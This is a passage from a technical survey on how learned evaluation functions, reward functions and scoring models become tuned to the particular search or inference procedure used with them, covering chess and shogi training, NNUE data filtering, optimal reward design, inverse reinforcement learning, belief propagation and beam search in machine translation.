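If the weights suit only the search that trained them, a program should play worse when it searches at a different depth. Hoki and Kaneko tested this on the thirteen piece values. They trained the values from 444 random starting points with a one-ply search and from 78 with a two-ply search, both with quiescence search added. In games where every version could search 50,000 positions per move, the weights trained at two plies averaged 58 Elo points higher than those trained at one. When the best set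 from each group played at one second per move, the two-ply weights won 56.4 per cent of the games, a lead of about 45 Elo points.

This comparison is controlled, but it covers only two search depths and thirteen weights, and its result has two possible explanations. Weights trained with a two-ply search may suit deep play because the training search is closer to the one used in play, which would make the difference a search artifact. Or the two-ply search may evaluate the expert's move and its alternatives more accurately, which would improve the weights for any kind of play. A match in which both sets of weights used a one-ply search would help to separate these explanations, because the one-ply weights should do better if the first is correct.

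Hoki and Kaneko also checked whether training at one ply carried over to deeper play. They took the full set of 40 million weights and a smaller set of about 2.5 million, both trained at one ply, and played them against each other at equal depths. The larger set won 77 per cent of the games at depth 2 and 84 per cent at depth 8, so the benefit of the extra weights did not shrink as the search deepened. However, any harm from shallow training would have affected both sets, so these matches could not detect it.

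Baxter and colleagues took a backgammon network that had learned from 270,000 games with a one-ply search, and trained copies of it for another 50,000 games with a two-ply search. Searching two plies instead of one changed the chosen move in 24 per cent of positions and gained a quarter of a point per game. Yet in matches of 1,600 games at two plies, neither TDLeaf nor TD-directed training produced a significant improvement over the original network. Baxter and colleagues infer that the best weights for the two depths are close together. The network may also have been stuck near a good solution, and backgammon has fewer of the sudden tactical swings that make chess positions hard to score.

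In *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*, Smith (1999) varied the training depth from one to six plies for chess piece values and from one to four for shogi, and concluded that learning effective weights did not require deep searches. This fits the backgammon result and suggests that a strong dependence on nominal depth is unlikely, at least for simple evaluation functions. Training on settled positions seems to matter more than depth.

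### NNUE and the removal of unsettled positions

Nearly all top chess engines now score positions with an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), a design Yu Nasu introduced for shogi. After each move, the program updates only the part of the network's first layer that the move affects, so the network is fast enough to score millions of positions during a search. Developers usually train it to reproduce scores from searches of limited depth, often blended with game results. These labels already include the tactics that the search found, so developers must decide how to handle positions where those tactics haven't happened yet.

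In the TalkChess forum post *Why NNUE trainer requires an online qsearch on each training position?*, nkg114mc described an early trainer for the chess engine Stockfish. For each training position, the trainer ran a quiescence search with the current network, found the position at the end of the best line, and updated the network on that position instead of the original. TDLeaf makes the same substitution but uses a full search to find the position.

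Stockfish developer Tomasz Sobczyk replied in January 2022 that the team had since moved to a simpler method. The newer trainer skipped any position where the king was in check or where the best move recorded in the data was a capture. This removed between 20 and 40 per cent of the data, depending on its source. The developers had also briefly tried storing the quiet position at the end of each line, but this made the files about 15 times larger. They could not test the idea properly, so they didn't know whether the simple filter was any worse than an exact one.

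Sobczyk recalled that including unsettled positions in the training data had made the engine around 100 Elo points weaker. In the same thread, nkg114mc reported a consistent loss of 60 to 80 points in Senpai 2, an engine that uses a linear evaluation instead of a neural network. Both figures are from developers' experience, and neither comes with game counts or error margins. But both developers reported that leaving out a large part of the data made the program stronger, even though their engines used different kinds of scorer.

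Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024), in *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, give an explicit filter for Chinese chess. They try every legal move from positions in 44,000 master games and 30,000 computer games, and keep a resulting position only if it passes three tests:

- The king is not in check.
- The static score is within 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) of the quiescence search's score.
- The static score is within 70 centipawns of the main search's score.

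Tan and Watkinson Medina chose both margins by testing. The network trained on this data beat the handcrafted evaluation by about 100 Elo points, but that gain comes from the network and the filtered data together. They describe serious damage from unsettled positions, including training that fails to converge and engines that give away pieces, but they report no match between networks trained with and without the filter.

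Their filter also removes more positions than Stockfish's. If one player faces a fork and the best reply is a quiet retreat, Stockfish's trainer keeps the position, and the network can learn that it is bad. Their third test removes it whenever the main search shows a large loss that the static score misses. But quiescence search misses forks too, so if the main search stops at such a position during play, the program relies on a network trained on few positions like it. A filter matched to the quiescence search would remove only positions whose tactics that search can resolve.

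A filtered network's score is best read as a forecast for a calm position, because the network has had little or no training on unsettled positions, whose scores the search will usually replace. KnightCap's results are consistent with this, since TDLeaf also trained the evaluation at the positions whose scores decided the move. TreeStrap is a partial exception, because it trained on unsettled positions too and still did best in its own tournament, but its targets came from a search and its scores still went through a quiescence search during play.

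Unsettled positions may add noise that makes a small network worse at everything, so the gains from filtering them out do not alone prove that the networks contain a search artifact. A match between a filtered and an unfiltered network with quiescence search switched off would help distinguish the two explanations. If the filtered network relies on that search, it should lose much or all of its advantage.

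## Reward functions fitted to a limited planner

In the chess and shogi programs, any fit between the weights and the training search was a by-product, whereas research on optimal rewards pursues that fit deliberately. The goal is to find the reward function that makes a particular limited planner behave best, even if that function does not accurately represent what the designer wants. Here the planner is the wrapper, and the scorer is a reward function, which rates every step of a plan instead of only the position at its end.

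### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg proposed the optimal reward framework in 2010. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, distinguishes two reward functions that designers usually treat as one. The designer's reward measures how well the agent has done, while the planner maximises the agent's internal reward. Sorg gives the example of a chess program whose designer cares only about winning. Wins are rare and come late, so it may help to also reward the program for taking the opponent's queen.

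The optimal reward problem is to find

R* = argmax_R E[ U_O(h) | planner G uses R in environment M ],

where h is the resulting sequence of states and actions, and U_O(h) is the designer's total reward for it. The planner is part of the definition, so a different planner can have a different best reward. A planner without limits would need no help, because it could already find the best behaviour under the designer's own reward.

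Suppose an agent stands outside a room. It can take 1 point and finish, or enter the room. Inside, it can take 5 points and finish, or walk back out. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. A planner that looks one step ahead counts 1 point for finishing and nothing for entering, so it takes the 1 point. A bonus of 2 for each entry corrects this, but it makes a planner that looks three steps ahead, and replans at every step, walk in and out forever. From inside the room, that planner values leaving, re-entering and then finishing at 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.85 points, which is more than the 5 it would get by finishing immediately.

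| Planner | Designer's reward only | With the bonus for entering |
|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | Takes 1 point | Takes 5 points |
| Looks three steps ahead | Takes 5 points | Walks in and out forever |

Once inside, the three-step planner can take the 5 points immediately, or it can walk out, come back in for another bonus and then take them, which is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.85. It therefore walks out, and does so again every time it returns.

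A bonus between 1 and 1.05 would work for both planners. But every bonus above 1 gives the one-step planner the same return, so fitting the reward to that planner gives no reason to prefer a bonus below 1.05. The bonus of 2 is a search artifact that comes from correctly solving the optimal reward problem for the one-step planner.

### Leaf values as rewards

A designer could also help the one-step planner by adding an evaluation function at the leaves, as chess programs do. Sorg, Singh and Lewis proved in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (2011) that this is equivalent to changing the reward in one restricted way.

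Let R_O(s, a, s′) be the designer's reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. Let γ be the discount factor (0.9 in the example) and L(s) the leaf evaluation. A plan of H steps through the states s_0, …, s_H then scores

Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} γ^t R_O(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + γ^H L(s_H).

Now remove the leaf evaluation and change the reward for every step to

R_L(s, a, s′) = R_O(s, a, s′) + γL(s′) − L(s).

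This change is called potential-based reward shaping. Over the whole plan, the added terms come to

Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} γ^t [γL(s_{t+1}) − L(s_t)] = Σ_{t=1}^{H} γ^t L(s_t) − Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} γ^t L(s_t) = γ^H L(s_H) − L(s_0).

Each state between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so those terms cancel, leaving the leaf evaluation minus L(s_0). Every plan from the current state has the same s_0, so subtracting L(s_0) does not change which plan scores highest. The constant might still affect an approximate planner, but Sorg and colleagues note that the planners they study behave identically under the two schemes.

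In the room example, the exact values are 5 inside the room and 4.5 outside. The shaping term is 0.9 × 5 − 4.5 = 0 for entering and 0.9 × 4.5 − 5 = −0.95 for leaving. Walking in and out now loses reward, and both planners take the 5 points.

General reward functions can express preferences that leaf values cannot. Suppose two plans lead from s_1 to s_3, one through s_2 and the other through s_4, and the designer's reward is zero throughout. Any leaf evaluation gives both plans the same score, γ²L(s_3), because they end in the same state. A general reward function can assign more reward to the step into s_2 than to the step into s_4, which makes the planner prefer the route through s_2. This matters only if the planner makes mistakes before it reaches the leaf.

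### Three kinds of planner error

Sorg and colleagues compare three planners to find out when such mistakes occur. Full finite-horizon planning considers every action and every possible next state to a fixed depth, and weights the outcomes by their exact probabilities. Its only error comes from stopping too soon. If L equals V*, the exact value of continuing optimally from each leaf, the error disappears and no general reward can do better.

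Sparse Sampling draws a few random next states for each action instead of considering them all. This makes its estimates noisy, and taking the maximum of noisy estimates tends to give too high a value. The errors arise at every level of the tree, so correct leaf values do not remove them.

UCT, the Monte Carlo tree search described earlier, also introduces an error by averaging over all its samples. Early trajectories include poor moves at later steps, chosen before the search had enough samples to avoid them, and these moves lower the average. The effect fades as the number of samples grows, but a planner with limited time may not draw enough of them. A leaf value can offset part of this error or of the sampling noise, while a general reward can act on each step where the error occurs.

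### Learning a reward through the planner

Policy gradient for reward design (PGRD) learns the internal reward while the agent acts. The reward R(s, a, s′; θ) has adjustable parameters θ. After each search, the agent chooses action a with probability

μ(a|s) = e^{τQ(s,a)} / Σ_b e^{τQ(s,b)},

where Q(s,a) is the planner's estimate under the internal reward, and a larger τ makes the agent choose the top-rated action more often. PGRD then observes the designer's reward and changes θ to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

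This requires the gradient of Q with respect to θ, which depends on the planner. In UCT, Q(s,a) is the average discounted internal reward over the sampled trajectories that begin with a, so

∇Q(s,a) = the average over those trajectories of Σ_{k=0}^{H−1} γ^k ∇R(s_k, a_k, s_{k+1}; θ).

Each update therefore changes the reward based on the steps that UCT sampled, weighted by how often it sampled them and how far ahead they were. Two planners with different depths or sample counts can receive different updates from the same experience. The formula also leaves out the effect of reward changes on which trajectories UCT samples. Sorg and colleagues justify this by noting that the effect vanishes with unlimited trajectories.

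The experiments used random 5×5 mazes with eight pits and with the start and goal in opposite corners. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and sent the agent back to the start. Falling into a pit also sent it back, after a one-step delay. In the Sparse Sampling tests, each move had a 20 per cent chance of going sideways, and the planner drew two next states per action and searched one to four steps ahead. In the UCT tests, moves always succeeded, and the planner sampled 100 trajectories of up to 15 steps.

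Deeper planning worked better with the designer's reward alone, but worse when leaf values were added. Under Sparse Sampling, even the exact V* worked better at leaves one step away than three, because the extra steps added more sampling error than they removed. The same pattern appeared with UCT between 5 and 15 steps. General rewards avoided this loss and led to near-optimal behaviour at every depth tested with UCT and at the depths reported for Sparse Sampling.

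In the UCT test at depth 5, the leaf values learned by PGRD also outperformed V*. Less accurate leaf values can therefore work better with a particular planner, much as the parameters of a graphical model can compensate for errors in approximate inference. A developer who chose between the two sets by accuracy alone would pick the worse one for this agent.

General rewards probably have a somewhat smaller advantage over leaf values than these results suggest. Under Sparse Sampling, PGRD's leaf values did worse than those learned by SARSA, an ordinary method for learning values, so PGRD had evidently not found the best ones. General rewards still beat both. But in a 5×5 maze, a table with an entry for every state, action and next state can directly reward the best action in each state, which would make planning almost unnecessary. Such a table would be impractical in a larger problem.

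### Bonuses for tree search on Atari games

In *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016) replaced the table with a neural network and tested PGRD on 25 Atari games. The network took the last four screens as input and produced a bonus for each action, which UCT added to the change in game score during planning. UCT sampled 100 trajectories of 100 frames before each decision. They trained the network for at most 5,000 games or a million steps, then played 20 more games with the bonus fixed to evaluate it.

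The bonus significantly improved play in 18 of the 25 games. Computing it raised the time per decision from about 200 to 300 milliseconds, so Guo and colleagues also gave plain UCT extra time, either to search 200 frames ahead or to sample 200 trajectories. UCT with the bonus did better than both of these versions in 15 of the 18 games.

| Game | Plain UCT | With learned bonus | Twice the depth | Twice the trajectories |
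|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*Bert | 2,706 | 47,599 | 6,444 | 4,456 |
| StarGunner | 21,050 | 826,785 | 33,000 | 22,755 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,928 | 10,312 | 6,259 | 4,967 |
| Space Invaders | 1,488 | 1,824 | 2,154 | 1,516 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 60,353 | 99,728 | 77,211 |

The examples Guo and colleagues examined involve consequences that the search does not reach in time. In Q*Bert, a character that jumps off the edge of the pyramid loses a life, but the fall takes many steps, during which the score does not change. The network gave a negative bonus for jumping off and positive bonuses for the other moves. In Ms. Pac-Man, it penalised continuing towards an enemy that was still some distance away. A deep enough search with enough trajectories could in principle find these dangers without a bonus.

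Some of this knowledge should be useful to any planner, since jumping off the pyramid is bad at any search depth. The size of the bonus is less likely to transfer, because PGRD tuned it for 100 trajectories of 100 frames. A longer search might reach the lost life itself and count the danger twice, which could be harmless or make the agent too cautious.

Neither paper tested whether a reward learned with one search setting still helps in another. Sorg and colleagues trained and evaluated each reward with the same planner and depth, and Guo and colleagues kept the depth and number of trajectories the same in training and evaluation. A direct test would use the bonus learned at 100 frames in a 200-frame search, and compare it with no bonus and with one learned at 200 frames. If the 100-frame bonus helped much less than the 200-frame bonus, that would be good evidence that the learned bonus is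 an artifact of the search.

### Transfer of searched rewards

Metoyer's *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (late 2026) tested transfer to a new task, but not to a new planner. Metoyer searched for internal rewards that would help PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, solve small grid-world puzzles. Each candidate rewarded the agent for satisfying four "needs", tied to seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and operating a door or box. An evolutionary search and a random search each tried 120 candidates on two tasks.

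On a third task, which the evolutionary search had not used, the reward it selected raised the average success rate during training from 0.004 to 0.457, but only 4 of 20 runs solved the task reliably. With a hand-designed reward that specified which key and door events mattered, the average success rate was 0.768 and all 20 runs solved the task.

Metoyer then added an action that set all four needs to zero and rewarded the agent as if it had satisfied them. On one of the original tasks, average success fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that PPO achieved without any added reward. The search could not reject rewards that this action would exploit, because the action did not exist yet. The bonus in the room example fails similarly when a longer lookahead gives the planner a new way to collect it. But Metoyer changed the environment and not the learning algorithm, so the result is only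 indirect evidence about changing a planner.

Some evidence suggests that a reward learned with one kind of agent can also be useful to another. Metoyer cites work by Zheng and colleagues, who learned internal rewards over many agent lifetimes and reported that the rewards also helped other kinds of agents.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers observe what an agent does and try to infer its reward. They face the same dependence from the other side, because behaviour results from the reward and the planner together. In the room example without any bonus, two different agents would both take the 1 point outside:

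- One looks a single step ahead, and the prize in the room is worth 5.
- The other looks ahead without limit, and the prize is worth 1, or 0.9 after the delay.

Both agents take the prize immediately if they start inside the room, so an observer cannot tell them apart even by watching them in every state. An observer who assumes unlimited lookahead will conclude that the prize is worth at most 1.11, even if the agent is shortsighted and the prize is worth 5.

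In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat a planner as a function p that turns a reward R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, since p can ignore the reward and always return π. Reversing the reward also leaves behaviour unchanged if the planner minimises where it used to maximise. Observing the agent in more tasks does not necessarily help identify the reward, because the planner may be consistently wrong.

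Choosing the simplest explanation of a policy can select the wrong planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both. One of the simplest pairs combines a planner that considers only immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever action the policy takes. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives a pair about as simple as the original. These results assume a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of a person's goals and biases would be much more complex than these degenerate pairs.

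Some ambiguity about the reward remains even when the planner is known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, under a standard model of noisy choice, behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential-based term. This term, γL(s′) − L(s) from the leaf-value proof, is harmless if the planner and discount factor stay the same.

A change of discount factor makes the term matter. Suppose somebody infers a reward with discount γ₁ and the inferred reward includes γ₁L(s′) − L(s). Under discount γ₂, this equals

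[γ₂L(s′) − L(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)L(s′).

As before, the bracketed part cancels along the plan except for the leaf term, which vanishes as the horizon grows. The remaining term is an extra reward for reaching s′. With discounts of 0.99 and 0.98 and L(s′) = 1,000, it adds 10 every time the agent enters that state. The behaviour used to infer the reward does not limit L, so this error can be arbitrarily large.

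Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that none of the three standard models of behaviour guarantees the right optimal policies if the assumed discount factor is wrong. They expected there that a small error in the discount factor would leave the inferred reward's policies similar to the true ones. However, their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that an arbitrarily small error can produce a reward nearly unrelated to the true one. This is a worst case over all possible rewards, which need not be typical, and restricting the rewards under consideration may exclude it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by the same researchers, cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which better models of behaviour led to smaller errors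 in the inferred reward.

### Assumptions that separate reward from planner

Researchers can make progress by adding assumptions about the planner. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks, and that either the rewards were known for some tasks or the demonstrator was close to optimal. They trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning, and adjusted the unknown rewards until the network's output matched the observed behaviour.

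Shah and colleagues tested their methods on simulated demonstrators in 14×14 grids, and measured how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner earned when it used the inferred reward. Averaged over all demonstrators, the planner earned 89.5 per cent with the method that used some known rewards, and 86.4 per cent with the method that assumed near-optimality. It earned 67.0 per cent when the demonstrator was assumed to be perfectly optimal, and 79.7 per cent when the demonstrator was assumed to be noisily optimal. When the planner and the rewards were learned together without starting from a near-optimal planner, the score was close to zero, as the impossibility result would suggest.

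The demonstrator most like a depth-limited search was one that saw only nearby rewards. When it always chose what looked best, learning its planner gave no improvement over assuming it was optimal, and all results were between 81 and 83 per cent. When its choices were noisy, learning the planner from known rewards earned 95.6 per cent, compared with 90.8 per cent for the better of the two fixed assumptions. The neural network also planned imperfectly. For an optimal demonstrator, the learned planners earned about 87 per cent, while an exact planning model earned 98 per cent.

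*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also learns how rewards lead to behaviour from cases where the reward is known. A planner's mistakes can even help an observer infer its reward, if the observer knows what those mistakes are. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so its behaviour does not reveal which it prefers. An over-optimistic agent risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, which reveals its preference.

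For learned scorers, varying the planner may be the most useful approach. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2024 result that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both their rewards and discount factors. Developers of an AI system have an easier task than observers of people, because they know the search procedure and can change it while keeping the scorer fixed. In the room example, the bonus of 2 looks harmless when the planner looks one step ahead, but a single run with three steps exposes the problem.

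## Scoring functions fitted to approximate inference and beam search

Structured prediction is machine learning that predicts many connected labels at once. In the 2000s, researchers in the field found that a model can compensate for errors in the procedure that uses it, much as an internal reward can compensate for a limited planner. They also proved some results about when this works and fails.

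### Models that score joint labellings

Suppose a program has to mark each pixel of a 30×30 image as foreground or background. Neighbouring pixels usually belong together, so the model scores whole labellings instead of single pixels:

S(y) = Σ_i a_i(y_i) + Σ_ij b_ij(y_i, y_j).

The term a_i measures how well the label y_i fits pixel i, and b_ij measures how well the labels of neighbours i and j go together. In a Markov random field, the probability of a labelling is proportional to e^{S(y)}.

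A program may need the single best labelling or marginal probabilities, such as the total probability of all labellings in which a given pixel is foreground. The image has 2⁹⁰⁰ labellings, about 10²⁷¹, which is too many to check individually. Fast exact methods exist when the connections form a tree and in a few other special cases, but in general the program has to approximate.

A common approximation is belief propagation, which passes messages between neighbouring nodes about which labels the evidence favours. It gives exact answers on a tree, but on a grid information can travel around a loop, so the algorithm may count the same evidence more than once. The model is the scorer, and belief propagation is the procedure wrapped around it.

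### Fitting a wrong model on purpose

Wainwright (2006), in *Inconsistent parameter estimation in Markov random fields*, studied a program that fits a model to clean examples and then uses it to recover a new example from a noisy observation. Each hidden label sets the distribution of a value Z, for example centred on −1 for one label and +1 for the other. The program observes

Y = αZ + √(1 − α²) · W,

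where W is random noise. At α = 0 the observation is pure noise, and at α = 1 it is perfect. The best estimate of Z weights the possible labels by their marginal probabilities, which the program can only approximate.

A model with parameters θ has exact marginals μ(θ) and approximate marginals τ(θ). Unlimited data determines the true marginals μ*. An ordinary fit then finds the true parameters θ*, for which μ(θ*) = μ*, whereas Wainwright's fit finds parameters θ̂ for which τ(θ̂) = μ*. These generally differ from θ*, and more data does not remove the difference.

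When the observation is pure noise, the prediction depends only on the marginals. The approximate method computes these correctly from the wrong model, because the fit has cancelled the method's error, but usually gets them wrong from the true model. Wainwright also proved that for a suitable class of approximations, a small change in the evidence causes only a limited change in the marginals. The wrong model therefore stays close to optimal when the observation is very noisy. When the observation is nearly perfect, the marginals hardly affect the prediction.

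As a simplified case, suppose a pixel is foreground with probability 0.7 (odds of 7 to 3). Suppose also that the approximate method squares the odds because it counts everything twice. Given the true model, it returns odds of 49 to 9, a probability of 0.84. The matching fit produces a model with odds of √(7/3), or about 1.53, so that squaring them gives 7 to 3. An observation then doubles or halves the model's odds before the method squares them.

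| Observation | Exact method, true model | Approximate method, true model | Approximate method, fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Doubles the odds | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Halves the odds | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.37 |

The fit corrects for double counting what the model already contains, but not for double counting the new observation. In the last row, the true model does better.

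Wainwright found a similar reversal in an experiment on an 8×8 grid with fairly strong connections, using tree-reweighted sum-product, a more stable relative of belief propagation. This approximate method predicted better with the wrong model for every α up to about 0.40, and slightly better with the true model above that. The choice of model had a modest effect in this test, since neither model's error was more than about 7 per cent above the best possible.

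Matching the fit to the approximation was not enough by itself. When Wainwright applied the same method to ordinary belief propagation on strongly connected grids, the error was up to 50 per cent above the optimum, and sometimes worse than the error from ignoring the connections. Ordinary belief propagation can converge to several different answers for such grids, so a small change in the evidence may move it from one to another.

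### Query Training

Wainwright's fit is exact when the program has observed nothing, but people rarely use a model that way. Lázaro-Gredilla, Lehrach and colleagues point out in *Query Training* (2020) that the fit can even do harm. If the unobserved variables form a tree, belief propagation with the true parameters is already exact and needs no compensation.

The method trains the model on the kind of predictions it will be used to make. It takes a training example, hides a random selection of its variables, and runs belief propagation for a fixed number of rounds to predict them. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the prediction error, and repeats this with other examples and selections. The resulting model assigns the data a lower likelihood but predicts better when used with belief propagation.

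Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested this on nine datasets with restricted Boltzmann machines, which connect the observed variables to a layer of hidden ones. Query Training had the lowest prediction error on eight of the nine datasets. On the Connect-4 dataset, its error was 0.148 bits per variable, against 0.238 for the best alternative. Some of this gain may come from practising the test task of filling in missing values, since the competing methods did not train on it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain depends on belief propagation.

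The paper also warns that if somebody switched to a sophisticated sampling method to measure how well such a model fits test data, "the results would likely be catastrophic". The experiments do not test this prediction. The researchers did run both belief propagation and a sampler on the competing models, and the choice made little difference for restricted Boltzmann machines. Running the same sampler on the query-trained models would have shown whether they were more sensitive to the switch.

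The double-counting example suggests that a more accurate inference method does not always make results worse. With no observation, exact calculation on the fitted model gives 0.60 instead of the correct 0.70. But when the observation halves the odds, exact calculation gives 0.43, which is closer to the correct 0.54 than the approximate method's 0.37.

Changing which pixels were hidden between training and testing did less damage than the warning about changing the inference procedure would suggest. A model of face images trained with randomly hidden pixels still beat its competitor at filling in missing 5×5 patches, with an error of 1.493 against 1.525. Both training and testing used belief propagation.

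### Approximations that no parameters can correct

A scoring function can compensate for approximate inference only if some setting of its parameters works with the approximate method. Kulesza and Pereira (2007) showed in *Structured Learning with Approximate Inference* that such a setting may not exist, even when the method has a guarantee on the quality of its answers.

Their example has three connected nodes. Node 1 can take label A or B, node 2 can take B or C, and node 3 can take C or A. Each pair of nodes shares one label and earns a reward if both take it. Only one pair can match at a time. If nodes 1 and 2 both take B, for instance, node 3 can't match either of them. The best labelling therefore matches the pair with the largest reward.

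The approximate method is a linear programming relaxation, which allows a node to take fractions of labels. If every node takes half of each of its labels, every pair contributes half its reward. With rewards of 4, 3 and 3, the best real labelling scores 4, but the half-and-half answer scores (4 + 3 + 3)/2 = 5. The relaxation returns that answer, which doesn't show which pair to match. The guarantee is that its score is never more than 1.5 times the best real score.

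Now suppose the rewards are learned. The inputs are (4, 3, 3), (3, 4, 3) and (3, 3, 4), the right answer is always to match the pair with the 4, and the model multiplies the three numbers by positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. With exact search, setting every weight to 1 solves the problem. With the relaxation, the right answer must score at least as much as the half-and-half one on every input:

- 4w₁ ≥ 3w₂ + 3w₃
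- 4w₂ ≥ 3w₁ + 3w₃
- 4w₃ ≥ 3w₁ + 3w₂

Adding these inequalities gives 4(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) ≥ 6(w₁ + w₂ + w₃), which is impossible for positive weights, so training cannot find positive weights that satisfy them all.

Learning can also fail when suitable weights exist. Kulesza and Pereira give a four-node example in which belief propagation gives the evidence at two of the nodes about 1.09 times its proper weight. The weights (1, −1) then label both training examples correctly, whereas exact search needs weights such as (−1, 1). They trained the model with the perceptron algorithm, which assumes exact search when it corrects the weights after each mistake. Each pass through the data changed the weights by (−0.05, +0.05), so training moved away from the solution, which a slow search over all possible weights would have found.

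Their positive result is for the linear relaxation, which they treat as an exact search over a larger set of answers that includes fractional ones. If some weight vector of length 1 scores the right labelling above every other answer in this set by at least γ, the perceptron makes at most R²/γ² mistakes, where R bounds the distance between the features of the right answer and those of any other. They also prove an error bound for noisy data.

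Weights that meet this condition also work with exact search on the same examples, because a right labelling that scores higher than every other answer in the larger set also scores higher than every other real labelling. A scorer trained with an approximation therefore does not necessarily depend on that approximation, although the belief propagation example shows that it can.

### Wider beams in machine translation

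The translation systems of the late 2010s provide a different kind of evidence, because their training involved no search. The models learned to predict each word of a human translation from the source sentence and the preceding words, and they scored a whole translation by summing the log-probabilities of its words. After training, developers used beam search to look for a high-scoring translation. The same model generated and scored the translations, whereas in PRM-guided beam search a separate model scores the steps.

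A wider beam usually finds translations with higher scores, but those translations can be worse. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that quality almost always fell beyond some width across eight language pairs. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. The main cause was that wider beams produced shorter translations. Dividing each score by the translation's length moved the best width to between 30 and 50 in most cases, but quality still fell beyond that. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) gave the problem its common name.

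Even a wide beam covers only a tiny part of the possible translations. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) developed a search guaranteed to find the top-scoring translation. Every added word lowers the total log-probability, so the search could drop any partial translation that already scored below the best complete one found so far. They ran it on 2,169 sentences from an English–German test set and measured quality in BLEU, which rates how closely the wording matches a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

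| Search | Top-scoring translation missed | Empty translation returned | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (beam of 1) | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam of 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

The model gave its highest score to an empty translation for more than half the sentences, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens (words or parts of words). A larger and better model still gave its highest score to the empty translation for 25.8 per cent of sentences.

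A small error in the model's probabilities can cause this. If a good translation takes twenty steps and the model gives each one a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has probability 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. If the model gives a probability of 0.001 to ending immediately, the empty translation is more probable. Sampling from the model would produce an empty translation only about once in a thousand attempts, but exact search would return it every time. A beam of ten drops it if ten other first words are more probable. A beam of a hundred is more likely to keep it, and the probabilities of the longer candidates then fall below it as words are added.

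Further tests by Stahlberg and Byrne suggest that length was most of the problem. On the roughly half of the test set for which these searches finished in time, a beam of 10 scored 37.0, as did exact search restricted to translations of the same length as the beam's. When they divided the model's scores by length, exact search scored 36.4 and the beam 36.3, so exact search no longer did worse. They still regarded dividing by length as a patch, because both results were below the plain beam's 37.0.

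*Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) found another cause in the training data, where some source sentences were paired with copies of themselves instead of translations. In its English–French tests, copies rose from 2.6 per cent of outputs with a beam of 1 to 3.5 per cent with a beam of 20. Copying cannot explain the empty translations, but both faults could lower quality in the same system.

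### A preference supplied by the beam

Small beams work well even though the model's most probable translation is so often empty. In *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) proposed that small beams add a bias that the model's score lacks, towards text in which surprisal (−log of each word's probability) is spread evenly. Some cognitive scientists think that people prefer such sentences.

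In the example above, using natural logarithms, the good translation has a surprisal of 0.36 at each of twenty steps, for a total of 7.13. The empty translation has a lower total, 6.91, all from one step. One of the penalties that Meister and colleagues tested is the sum of the squared surprisals, which is 47.7 for the empty translation and 2.5 for the good one. Subtracting even a hundredth of this penalty from each score gives the good translation the higher score, −7.16 against −7.39.

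They also proved that beam search gives the exact solution to a problem that combines the model's score with a sufficiently strong penalty for departing from the most probable choices at each step. This is weak evidence for the explanation, since one can describe many procedures as maximising some suitably chosen score. Their experiments are stronger evidence. On 1,000 test sentences, the score for ordinary beam search fell from 36.42 BLEU with a beam of 5 to 14.66 with a beam of 500. With the better penalties, the score at 500 was still about 36.

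However, the penalties that measured evenness of surprisal most directly performed worst. The more successful ones also penalised high surprisal itself, so avoiding very improbable steps may matter more than spreading surprisal evenly. Dividing scores by length also prevented most of the collapse, though it performed slightly worse than the best penalties. In 2023, *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation* still described the link between beam search and evenness as a hypothesis.

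### Fitted scorers and fitted wrappers

A query-trained graphical model and a translation model can both get worse when the search improves, but for different reasons. Training fits the graphical model's parameters to belief propagation, so part of what the model has learned is an artifact of that algorithm. The translation model learned from human translations, with no beam search during training, so its excessive scores for short outputs are an ordinary error that a narrow beam hid.

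In translation, developers instead fitted the search to a finished model by choosing the beam width that gave the best translations. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes using a narrow beam to correct short translations as "fighting fire with fire", and notes that the length problem may also cancel any real gains from better search. Stahlberg and Byrne add that length corrections often work only for the beam size used to tune them.

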